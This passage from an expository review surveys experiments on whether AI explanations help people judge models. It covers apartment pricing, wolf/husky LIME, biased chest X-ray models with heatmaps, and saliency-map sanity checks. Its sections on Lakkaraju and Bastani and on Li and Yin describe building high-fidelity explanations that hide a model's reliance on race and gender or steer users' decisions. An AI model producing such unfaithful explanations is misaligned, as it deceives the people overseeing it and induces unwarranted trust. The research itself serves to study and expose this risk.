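*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had both AI advice and explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. Most of this came from the advice, because they did better than people who had only the advice by just 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of people who had only the advice, where no effect would give 50%.

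Even this figure may be too high. The largest benefits appeared in the studies with the greatest risk of bias, for example from how they assigned people to groups or reported results. When Haag left those studies out, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals (which show what input change would have altered the output) did not differ significantly in how much they helped. Haag's measure is the share of correct decisions, so part of the small average gain could be the compliance effect described in the worked example.

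Atf and Lewis found a stronger link between explanations and trust, though their correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. If half the people in a study had explanations, a correlation of 0.2 would mean a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups. This suggests that explanations affect trust more than accuracy, but the comparison is rough because the two analyses pooled different studies and measured explanations in different ways.

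Atf and Lewis's figure also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Sixty of their 90 studies used surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Their definition of trust covers both "trust empowerment", in which people get all the relevant information and make up their own minds, and "trust enforcement", in which someone instils trust by showing people selected data. The second is close to induced trust, as this account uses the term. Pooling the two makes sense for testing whether explanations raise trust at all, but it hides the difference that matters to a user.

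*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The paper found no significant difference between systems that gave explanations and systems that did not.

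The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together did better still, but when the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people used an AI system that was right 73% of the time on two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
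|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People evidently knew enough about the birds to reject many of the AI's wrong answers while still learning from the right ones. They were barely better than chance at judging the hotel reviews, and they lost more than they gained by overruling the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The results fit this hypothesis, but the researchers did not test it directly.

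Users may need to find out how the cases turned out before they can learn which advice to trust. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis for experiments in which participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback. People and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better when they had both explanations and feedback.

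The second estimate comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked, one at a time, the factors Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, such as the type of task, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

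## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Averages over many tasks can hide the cases where an explanation would be most useful, when a model is badly wrong and a careful person could catch it. Several teams have studied such cases by giving people a model with a known fault, letting only some of them see how it worked, and checking who noticed the fault. In some of these experiments, almost everyone who saw the explanations noticed the fault. In others, the explanations made people less likely to correct it.

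### An apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, which they first reported in 2018 and published in final form in 2021. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited participants on the odd-jobs website Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its square footage, distance from the subway, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

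In the first experiment, four groups of about 250 people also saw a model's price. Two groups learned that the model used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and two that it used all eight facts. One group in each pair could see the formula, and the other saw only a closed box that turned facts into a price. A fifth group had no model. The simpler formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

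The researchers built the eight-input formula around the same three numbers. With one exception, they chose apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded price. Since the model's prices were the same for everyone, any difference in the groups' behavior came from how the researchers had presented the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then priced twelve more without learning the answers. For each one they guessed the model's price, saw what it really was, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate. The first ten were ordinary. The twelfth was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the formula prices like this:

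350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = $1,516,000

Participants saw this rounded to $1.5 million. The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms nearly double the predicted price of a small one-bedroom home. Nobody has sold this apartment, so it has no true price, but the researchers were confident that the model had overpriced it.

The researchers expected people who could see the model's formula to be better at catching the mistake, but those people were worse. They lowered the model's price by about $70,000 on average, compared with about $195,000 for people who couldn't see the formula. Average estimates were $1.48 million and $1.38 million in the two groups that saw the formula, and $1.36 million and $1.25 million in the two groups that didn't.

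The formula brought no benefit on the ten ordinary apartments to make up for this.

| Average for the ordinary apartments | Two inputs, formula shown | Eight inputs, formula shown | Two inputs, formula hidden | Eight inputs, formula hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's price | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Gap between own estimate and the model's price | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
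| Error in own estimate of the sale price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |

People who saw the short formula were much better than the others at predicting the model's prices, so they had understood it. But they followed the model no more closely than others shown the model did, and they priced the apartments no more accurately. The group with no model had an average error of $331,000, so seeing the model's price helped a good deal, and how the team presented the model hardly mattered. Everyone with a model would have done even better by copying its prices. Seeing the formula didn't change how much people used good prices, but it made them follow a bad one more closely, so they became worse at telling good prices from bad ones.

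The eleventh apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a milder version of the same fault. People who saw the model's formula made larger errors when estimating the apartment's sale price than people who used a model whose formula was hidden, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

### A rise in confidence that did not last

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were slightly more confident in the model's prices than people who saw an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. The difference was statistically significant, at 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But the people who saw the formula did not follow the model more closely.

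The second experiment was almost identical, but it used 750 new participants, and the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones, in case New York prices had confused people. This time the difference in confidence was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had fewer people, which makes a real difference harder to detect, but the effect had also shrunk from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.07. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison, so there was already a fair chance that the first result was a fluke.

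The odd result about the twelfth apartment did replicate. Once again, people who saw a formula corrected its price less than people who did not. A researcher who measured only confidence would have found a small benefit from showing the formula in one experiment and none in the next, and would have missed the harm in both.

### Too much detail, or a reason to believe the price

For the third experiment, 1,000 new people estimated all twelve prices before they heard anything about a model. They then saw the model's price for each apartment beside their own first estimate and gave a final one. The harm from seeing the formula disappeared, and people who saw it corrected the model's price for the twelfth apartment about as much as people who did not. The two groups also gave the model's advice about the same weight on the other apartments.

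Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment's strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number is in front of you. In the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's price. Those with the short formula could work out that it would be about $1.5 million. Those with the closed box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price. Anchoring on that lower guess made their final estimates better.

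The fourth experiment tested this account on another 800 people, using only the two-input model. Participants did not have to guess the model's price estimate, which removed that anchor. The researchers showed half of them a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to consider this. They used the 726-square-foot apartment again and added an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

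| Average estimate | Formula shown | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model's price $1.5 million), no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, with warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model's price about $1.1 million), no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's price than those who didn't see it, as before. No guess of their own was on the screen, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain the result. With the warning, the two groups no longer differed significantly on either apartment.

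The team concludes that the cause was probably too much information, which fits the effect of the warning. But if detail were the problem, a formula with eight weights should distract people more than one with two, and the number of inputs had no strong effect on how well people corrected the mistake. The short formula also contains only three numbers.

The formula may also have given people a reason to accept the price. Most people believe that extra bathrooms add value, so a line that adds $350,000 per bathroom makes $1.5 million look like the result of sensible reasoning. People shown the closed box had no such reassurance. A warning about the layout would weaken both this effect and that of distraction, and the researchers cannot tell the two apart because they did not record what people looked at or thought.

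The warning appeared only on apartments that the model had overpriced, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning would lead people to reject accurate prices for unusual homes. Using it also requires knowing which homes are unusual. The team suggests training a second model to flag them, but did not test one.

While designing the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a small trial that points to another risk. Participants made a first estimate of each apartment's price, then saw the model's price and its workings before moving on to the next. Those who saw the short formula soon began to make first estimates close to the model's price, which they had not yet seen. They had apparently absorbed the formula's weights, much as Bauer and colleagues' estate professionals absorbed what they learned from explanations about balconies and Green voters. This is useful when the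 weights are good, but a buyer who has come to believe that every bathroom is worth $350,000 no longer has an independent opinion with which to check the model.

### What would have changed the price

A formula shows how a model calculates a price. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led the model to a different price. For example, the formula given earlier prices a 100 m² house 10 km from the city at $310,000. A single counterfactual is that the price would be $260,000 if the house had only 75 m². An interval counterfactual gives ranges, such as that the price would be at least $50,000 lower for any house with 70 to 75 m² that is 10 to 12 km from the city. The buyer can use these ranges to learn about a group of similar houses instead of one.

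Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared both kinds of explanation with SHAP scores and with no explanation. They randomly assigned 236 people to the four groups. The model predicted house prices from ten inputs and explained 77% of the variation in prices held out from training. The data were synthetic but based on the Dutch housing market.

The experiment had three parts:

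1. Participants saw 20 houses with the AI's price and, except in the control group, an explanation. They estimated the true price of each house and then learned it.
2. They saw 20 more houses without the AI's price and estimated both the true price and the AI's. They then learned both, and saw the explanation if their group had one.
3. For each of 30 houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Bad estimates lowered their score, and with it their chance of winning a £50 gift card. In half these cases the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

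In the first part, people with interval counterfactuals made more accurate estimates than people with no explanation. In the third part, when they could see all ten facts, they also chose the AI more often. Neither SHAP scores nor single counterfactuals had a significant effect on accuracy or reliance. When some facts were hidden, all four groups chose the AI most of the time and at similar rates. No kind of explanation made people better at predicting the AI's prices in the second part.

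Röber and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types, but the evidence is weaker than that. Single counterfactuals and SHAP scores moved accuracy in the same direction, though by less, and the discussion section acknowledges that the types did not differ significantly from one another. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly fails to, even when the real difference between the two is tiny. Each person also saw only one kind of explanation, although the abstract calls the design "within-subjects", which would mean that each person tried every kind. The comparison is therefore between groups of about 59 different people, and chance differences between those people could affect the results.

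In the first part, participants could see the AI's price, and the AI was usually more accurate than they were, so they could improve simply by staying closer to its price. Röber and colleagues nevertheless treat accuracy in this part as a sign that people understood the model. Predicting the AI's price without seeing it is a better test of understanding, and the intervals made no difference there. Relying more on the model helped participants in this experiment because the model was good. The researchers did not vary its accuracy, and they say a study that did would be needed to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. This experiment could not show whether interval counterfactuals would also lead people to accept the model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

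Counterfactuals have done better in studies that ask people what they think of the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical training saw counterfactuals, LIME or a third kind of explanation for an image classifier. Those who saw counterfactuals scored higher on questionnaires about understanding, trust and satisfaction. According to Röber and colleagues, such ratings consistently favour counterfactuals, while tests of what people can do give mixed results.

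### Explanations that exposed a bad classifier

In the wolf and husky experiment, explanations helped people notice a fault. The classifier had mislabeled two of the ten photographs that the students saw, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing explanations, fewer than half the students worked out from these mistakes that the classifier was relying on snow. When the explanations highlighted the snow, almost all of them did, and most of those who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it.

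The students might only have become more cautious, but caution cannot explain the result of another experiment by LIME's developers. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to choose between two versions of the religion classifier. The original relied on stray words such as "Posting", and the other was trained on data from which the developers had removed many of these words.

| Accuracy | Original version | Cleaned version |
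|---|---|---|
| Posts from the same collection as the training data | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Web pages on the same subjects | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Participants, who had some basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning, saw explanations from the two versions side by side and picked the one they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose the cleaned version, although the other scored higher on the original collection. Greater suspicion of AI in general would not have given them a reason to prefer either one.

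The developers then let people repair the original classifier. Participants looked at explanations for ten texts and marked words they thought should not count, and the developers retrained the classifier without those words. New participants did the same with the retrained versions. After three rounds, the classifiers were much better at sorting web pages. Each round took a participant less than four minutes on average. People also largely agreed on which words to remove, so the improvement was probably not luck.

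These experiments show that ordinary people can use explanations to find a serious fault that a test score does not reveal. But the fault was well suited to LIME, which highlights words or parts of a picture, because the model was using the wrong ones. LIME would have been much less help with a price model that used the right inputs but gave one of them too much weight.

### Clinicians and a biased model

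Highlighting should also help people notice when a medical model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 study of hospital clinicians. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

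Each clinician judged two patients without AI help, then six with an AI model's ratings. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the team had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI help, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reports the changes from this baseline.

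| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy they had lost with the biased model. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, clinicians could have ignored the model and returned to about 73%. They did slightly better with heatmaps whether the model was biased or accurate, so there is little sign that the heatmaps helped them tell the two apart.

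Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness, and that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the ratings. For instance, a heatmap might highlight signs of low bone density, which is common in people over 80 but does not indicate whether they have pneumonia. Malcom and Smith report that Jabbour explained the failure by saying clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

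The study was an online survey, and clinicians might be more or less careful at the bedside. Each clinician also saw only a few ratings from biased models, so they had little chance to learn what mistakes those models made.

Newer clinical research has not settled the question. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice because the heatmap always came last.

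*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans, with no AI, with AI predictions, or with predictions and marks on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. When it was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as with no AI. For a clinician who would be right 70% of the time without AI, that would raise accuracy to about 81%.

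That result concerns only correct advice and compares marked predictions with no help at all, so it can't show whether the marks helped clinicians reject wrong advice, or how much they added to the bare prediction. The trial also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, which is a useful warning against teaching them simply to distrust AI. But this is partly because the AI gave correct advice four times as often as wrong advice. With a model as poor as Jabbour's biased ones, clinicians could easily lose more accuracy by accepting wrong advice.

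*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment that varied whether a clinical system's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. So explanations can help clinicians who receive a mixture of good and bad advice, although they did not help in the Michigan study.

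### An obvious fault, attention and knowing what to look for

Relying on snow to identify a wolf, or on the word "Posting" to classify a text about religion, is an obvious fault once someone points it out. People know, for example, that an animal's species does not depend on the weather. Each part of the apartment formula, however, looks reasonable. Bathrooms and floor space do add value, and $350,000 per bathroom gave acceptable prices for most apartments in an expensive neighbourhood. The fault appears only when an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom, so a person has to look at the apartment to notice it.

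Someone who doesn't know how to read an explanation may miss even a glaring fault. The Michigan researchers knew that a model can use bone density as a clue to age, so they saw at once what a highlighted bone meant. A clinician who didn't know about such shortcuts might have taken the highlight for a quirk of the display, or assumed that the AI had found something real. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of clinicians, also cites work in which explanations were ineffective at finding spurious correlations, which are patterns like the link between wolves and snow that hold in the training data but not in general. The students in the wolf experiment had an advantage because they had graduate training in machine learning. LIME's developers had chosen them for that training, since the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations.

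People can know enough to spot a mistake and still miss it because they don't pay attention to the relevant fact. Everyone in the apartment experiments could see that the home had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and presumably knew that this was strange, but the two-input model did not use the number of bedrooms. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after the example of a model that is good at predicting who will go to the cinema in a given week but should be overruled when someone has just broken a leg. Many people who were reading the apartment model's formula seem to have given the unusual layout too little weight until a message pointed it out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* likewise reports that clinicians were more prone to follow AI too readily when an explanation was very reassuring or when they were short of time.

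The experiments also gave people different tasks, and people may well be better at finding a model's faults when that is their task. The students and the people on Mechanical Turk were all examining a model. The students had to say whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, and the people on Mechanical Turk had to pick the better of two classifiers or find words that should not count. The apartment buyers and the clinicians had to price a home or diagnose a patient, and checking the model was at most a means to that end.

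Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the twelfth apartment by reading the formula, seeing that it put a high value on extra bathrooms regardless of the rest of the home, and working out which home would make it fail. The formula was very useful to them because they were looking for its weak point, but it hindered people who only wanted a price.

It is hard to say which of these differences matters most, because the successful and unsuccessful experiments differ in nearly all of them. The researchers also measured success differently. A student could pass the wolf experiment by naming snow, whereas a clinician had to set the model's advice aside and reach the right diagnosis. Only the warning about unusual apartments isolated one factor, because it drew people's attention to the layout while the model and the task stayed the same.

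A house buyer who reads "near a large city: +$100,000" has few of the students' advantages, because the line is sensible, it concerns one house, and the buyer is thinking about the house rather than about how the model might fail. The third apartment experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to study the house and write down a price before looking at the model or its reasons. People who did this were better at correcting the formula's mistake than people who saw the formula first. It works only for buyers who know local prices well enough to make a reasonable first estimate.

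## Convincing explanations that misdescribe the model

The formula that some of the apartment buyers saw was the model itself, but a post hoc explanation can give sensible reasons for a price that the model calculated in another way.

Suppose that in one region the share of residents from an ethnic minority rises steadily with distance from the city. It is 20% in a district 10 km out and 70% in one 35 km out, and in general the percentage is twice the number of kilometres. A developer trains a model that ignores distance:

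price = $150,000 + $2,000 × floor area in m² − $2,000 × minority share in %

For the 100 m² house 10 km out, this gives 150,000 + 200,000 − 40,000 = $310,000, the same as the formula that uses distance. In this region, taking off $2,000 per percentage point amounts to taking off $4,000 per km, so the two formulas agree on every house. If the developer explains the model with the distance formula, the buyer reads "near a large city: +$100,000". An accurate line would be "few minority residents in the district: +$100,000", and many buyers would object to it.

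The line about the city is plausible, meaning convincing to the reader. It is not faithful, because the model never used distance. Its fidelity, or how often its predictions match the model's, is 100%. Some researchers use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, including Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), but the two terms have to be kept separate here.

The difference affects prices when the district changes. If the district's minority share rises from 20% to 40%, the model's estimate for the house falls by $40,000 to $270,000, while the explanation still implies $310,000. The owner could not have learned from the explanation that the estimate depends on the minority share.

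Comparing predictions on existing houses cannot expose the substitution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a general limit of methods that study only inputs and outputs, since several incompatible explanations can fit them equally well. Testing combinations that don't occur in the region can help. For example, the model would price a house 35 km out in a district with a 20% minority share as if it were 10 km out. SHAP mixes inputs from different houses in this way, so it would attribute none of the prediction to distance, provided someone had included the minority share among the inputs.

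The same confusion can make a model look worse than it is. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The formula could predict COMPAS's scores well without showing how COMPAS calculated them.

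### When a misleading explanation can exist

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) worked out when an explanation can mislead users about whether to trust a model. They sort the model's inputs into desired ones, which users expect a good model to use; prohibited ones, which users expect it to leave out; and neutral ones, which users don't mind it using or leaving out. They assume that people trust a model if its explanation includes the desired inputs, omits the prohibited ones and has high enough fidelity. An explanation is misleading if it leads people to a different decision about trust than seeing the model itself would.

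Their first proof is much like the house example. Suppose two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value, and the user wants the model to use *x*₁ and prohibits it from using *x*₂. The model answers "yes" whenever *x*₂ is at least 0. The explanation is that it answers "yes" whenever *x*₁ is at least 0. The explanation matches the model's answers in every case, so its fidelity is perfect, but it includes only the input that the model doesn't use.

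Real inputs rarely match so exactly, and a second proof covers approximate matches. A misleading explanation exists if

*e* + 2*r* + *a* ≤ *t*

Here *t* is the rate of disagreement with the model that the user will tolerate, and *e* is the rate for the best explanation of any kind. *r* is how often the best model without the prohibited inputs disagrees with the actual model, and *a* is the fidelity lost by requiring an explanation of the model without those inputs to contain only what the user finds acceptable. If *e*, *r* and *a* are each 1%, the left side is 4%, so even a user who demands 95% agreement can receive a misleading explanation.

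The condition depends heavily on *r*, which is small when the permitted inputs together predict the prohibited one, as a postcode can predict race. An explanation can then hide race with almost no loss of fidelity. If the other inputs were poor predictors of race, an explanation without it would probably fail to match the model, and a strict fidelity requirement would offer some protection.

### The bail study

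Lakkaraju and Bastani tested their account on 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 were at least somewhat familiar with it. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use or leave out when predicting who would flee or commit a crime if released. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

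The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two desired facts. Its predictions were right for 83% of defendants held out from training. The model was a short list of rules, so students could read it directly. Each of the 41 students in this stage read either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

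| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. That ratio probably compares eight people out of nine with one out of eleven. If one more of the eleven had trusted the model, the ratio would have halved, so it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be elsewhere. But a gap that wide between two such groups would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The evidence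 that hiding race and gender raised trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adding the desired facts raised it further.

The participants were students answering one hypothetical question, and judges deciding real cases might examine an explanation more closely. The survey had also asked participants which facts a model should use, which may have made them pay more attention to race and gender. But the researchers warned all of them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and most readers of the two explanations without race and gender still trusted the model.

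The students who rejected the model mostly cited race and gender in their written reasons, so they didn't trust it to judge defendants without regard to either. They did not necessarily doubt its accuracy. The share of students who trusted it to disregard race and gender rose from about one in eleven to about eight in nine although the model hadn't changed, which makes this a clear case of induced trust.

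Six more students could question the system, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This is encouraging, but six is a small sample, and these students had already identified race as the main concern. A house buyer who has never thought about the ethnic make-up of districts would not know to ask about it.

People may not notice anything wrong with an altered explanation, even when it changes their decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared altered explanations with ordinary ones from SHAP and LIME in four tasks, such as guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000. Everyone doing a task saw the same AI predictions. Explanations altered to disadvantage one group made people's decisions significantly less fair in three of the tasks,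 on at least one of two fairness measures. Yet people rated these explanations no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones.

Li and Yin also altered explanations to steer people towards better answers, and this raised their accuracy in three of the four tasks. An explanation can therefore help people decide well without describing the model faithfully. But the participants were following a hint from whoever altered the explanation, and could not tell whether it was meant to help them.

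### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

Explanations can also misdescribe a model when nobody intends to mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of drawing heatmaps. They replaced the weights of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, the numbers it had learned, with random ones. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked back until the whole network was random, redrawing the heatmap at each stage.

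If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, scrambling the network should change it a great deal. Heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the team scrambled. Integrated Gradients and a related method gave mixed results. After several rounds of scrambling, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph, but the parts that counted for and against the answer were thoroughly mixed up.

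In a second test, the team trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

This is probably because some of these methods mostly trace outlines. An edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without using any model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A bird's outline looks like a good reason to call something a bird, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can lead a viewer to accept it as the network's reason.

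These heatmaps fail the causal test of warrant, under which damage to the model should change the user's trust. A person who judged the network only by an unchanged heatmap would trust the damaged version as much as the original. The experiment had no human participants, but this conclusion doesn't require them, because people can't respond to a difference the heatmap doesn't show.

Later researchers kept the idea of the test but disputed some of its results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its heatmaps highlighted the right object and looked different from a random network's. The earlier failure may therefore have been partly due to the choice of pictures, since almost any heatmap for a photograph of a single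 bird will highlight the bird.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the scrambling test. A heatmap of random noise scores very well because each new one is unrelated to the last. And a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay partly the same. If the early layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot respond to it, so the lake should stay blank even after someone scrambles the later layers. This justification is weaker once the early layers are scrambled too. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of pictures to see whether the network's answer changed as the heatmaps implied. Guided Backpropagation did better on that test than several methods that beat it on the scrambling test.

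The verdict can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of a network and compared heatmaps from a new method before and after. The similarity was about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, where 1 means no change, and about 0.5 on a third.

Researchers still use the test, mainly to rule methods out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations, calls it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still give users no useful information. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, reports that every method passed but cautions that this "does not by itself establish scientific validity".

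Even a heatmap that reveals a fault may not persuade people to reject the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. One model relied on picture backgrounds, and most testers noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected. On a scale from 1 (definitely don't sell it) to 5, their median rating for this model was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Some testers still recommended selling the faulty model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

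### When bogus explanations don't work

False explanations do not always persuade people. In the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 80 people judged whether each of ten songs had come first or last, then saw an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Forty of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of these 40 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw no explanations.

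The experiment shows that bogus explanations do not always make people more compliant. It does not show that they make people less compliant, because the difference is small enough to be chance. The participants also had good reason to keep their own answers, which were right about two-thirds of the time.

By contrast, participants reported more trust when they saw explanations, with a median rating of −0.22 compared with −0.55 without them, on a scale from −2 to 2, although only 31 people filled in the questionnaire. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which could not have been assessed from the information the team said the AI used. No participant pointed this out, though one noticed that the explanations contradicted each other.

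Sadeghi and colleagues found the opposite effect on behaviour. They gave 162 people predictions about whether someone was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day and whether water was safe to drink. The predictions were random and right half the time. Some participants also saw reasons based on similar cases in the data, which had played no part in the predictions. When the system disagreed with them, these participants had 2.18 times the odds of switching to its answer, so someone who would otherwise switch half the time would switch 69% of the time. Participants who saw reasons also reported more trust in the system and more confidence in their final answers.

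Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that the results of such experiments depend on how easily people can judge the answer for themselves. Most people have some sense of which song might win a contest, but few can tell from a list of chemical measurements whether water is safe. This would explain why their result conflicts with the Eurovision one, but their experiment included no easy task for comparison. They also expected explanations to sway unsure participants more than confident ones, but found no significant evidence of that. Still, the house buyer is probably more like the water testers than the Eurovision fans.

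### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining complicated ones. An interpretable model provides its own faithful explanation. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model only 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has no basis for trusting either the explanation or the model.

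Agreement on outputs doesn't measure how many explanations are true, so the 90% argument is too simple. In the house example, the explanation matches the model's output for every house but gives the wrong input as the reason each time. An explanation can also be true but incomplete. For example, "Another square metre would add $2,000 to this price" might be exactly right about a network that nobody can read. Rudin argues that partial explanations often leave out what matters. In one example, the heatmap for why a photograph might show a husky looks essentially the same as the one for why it might show a flute.

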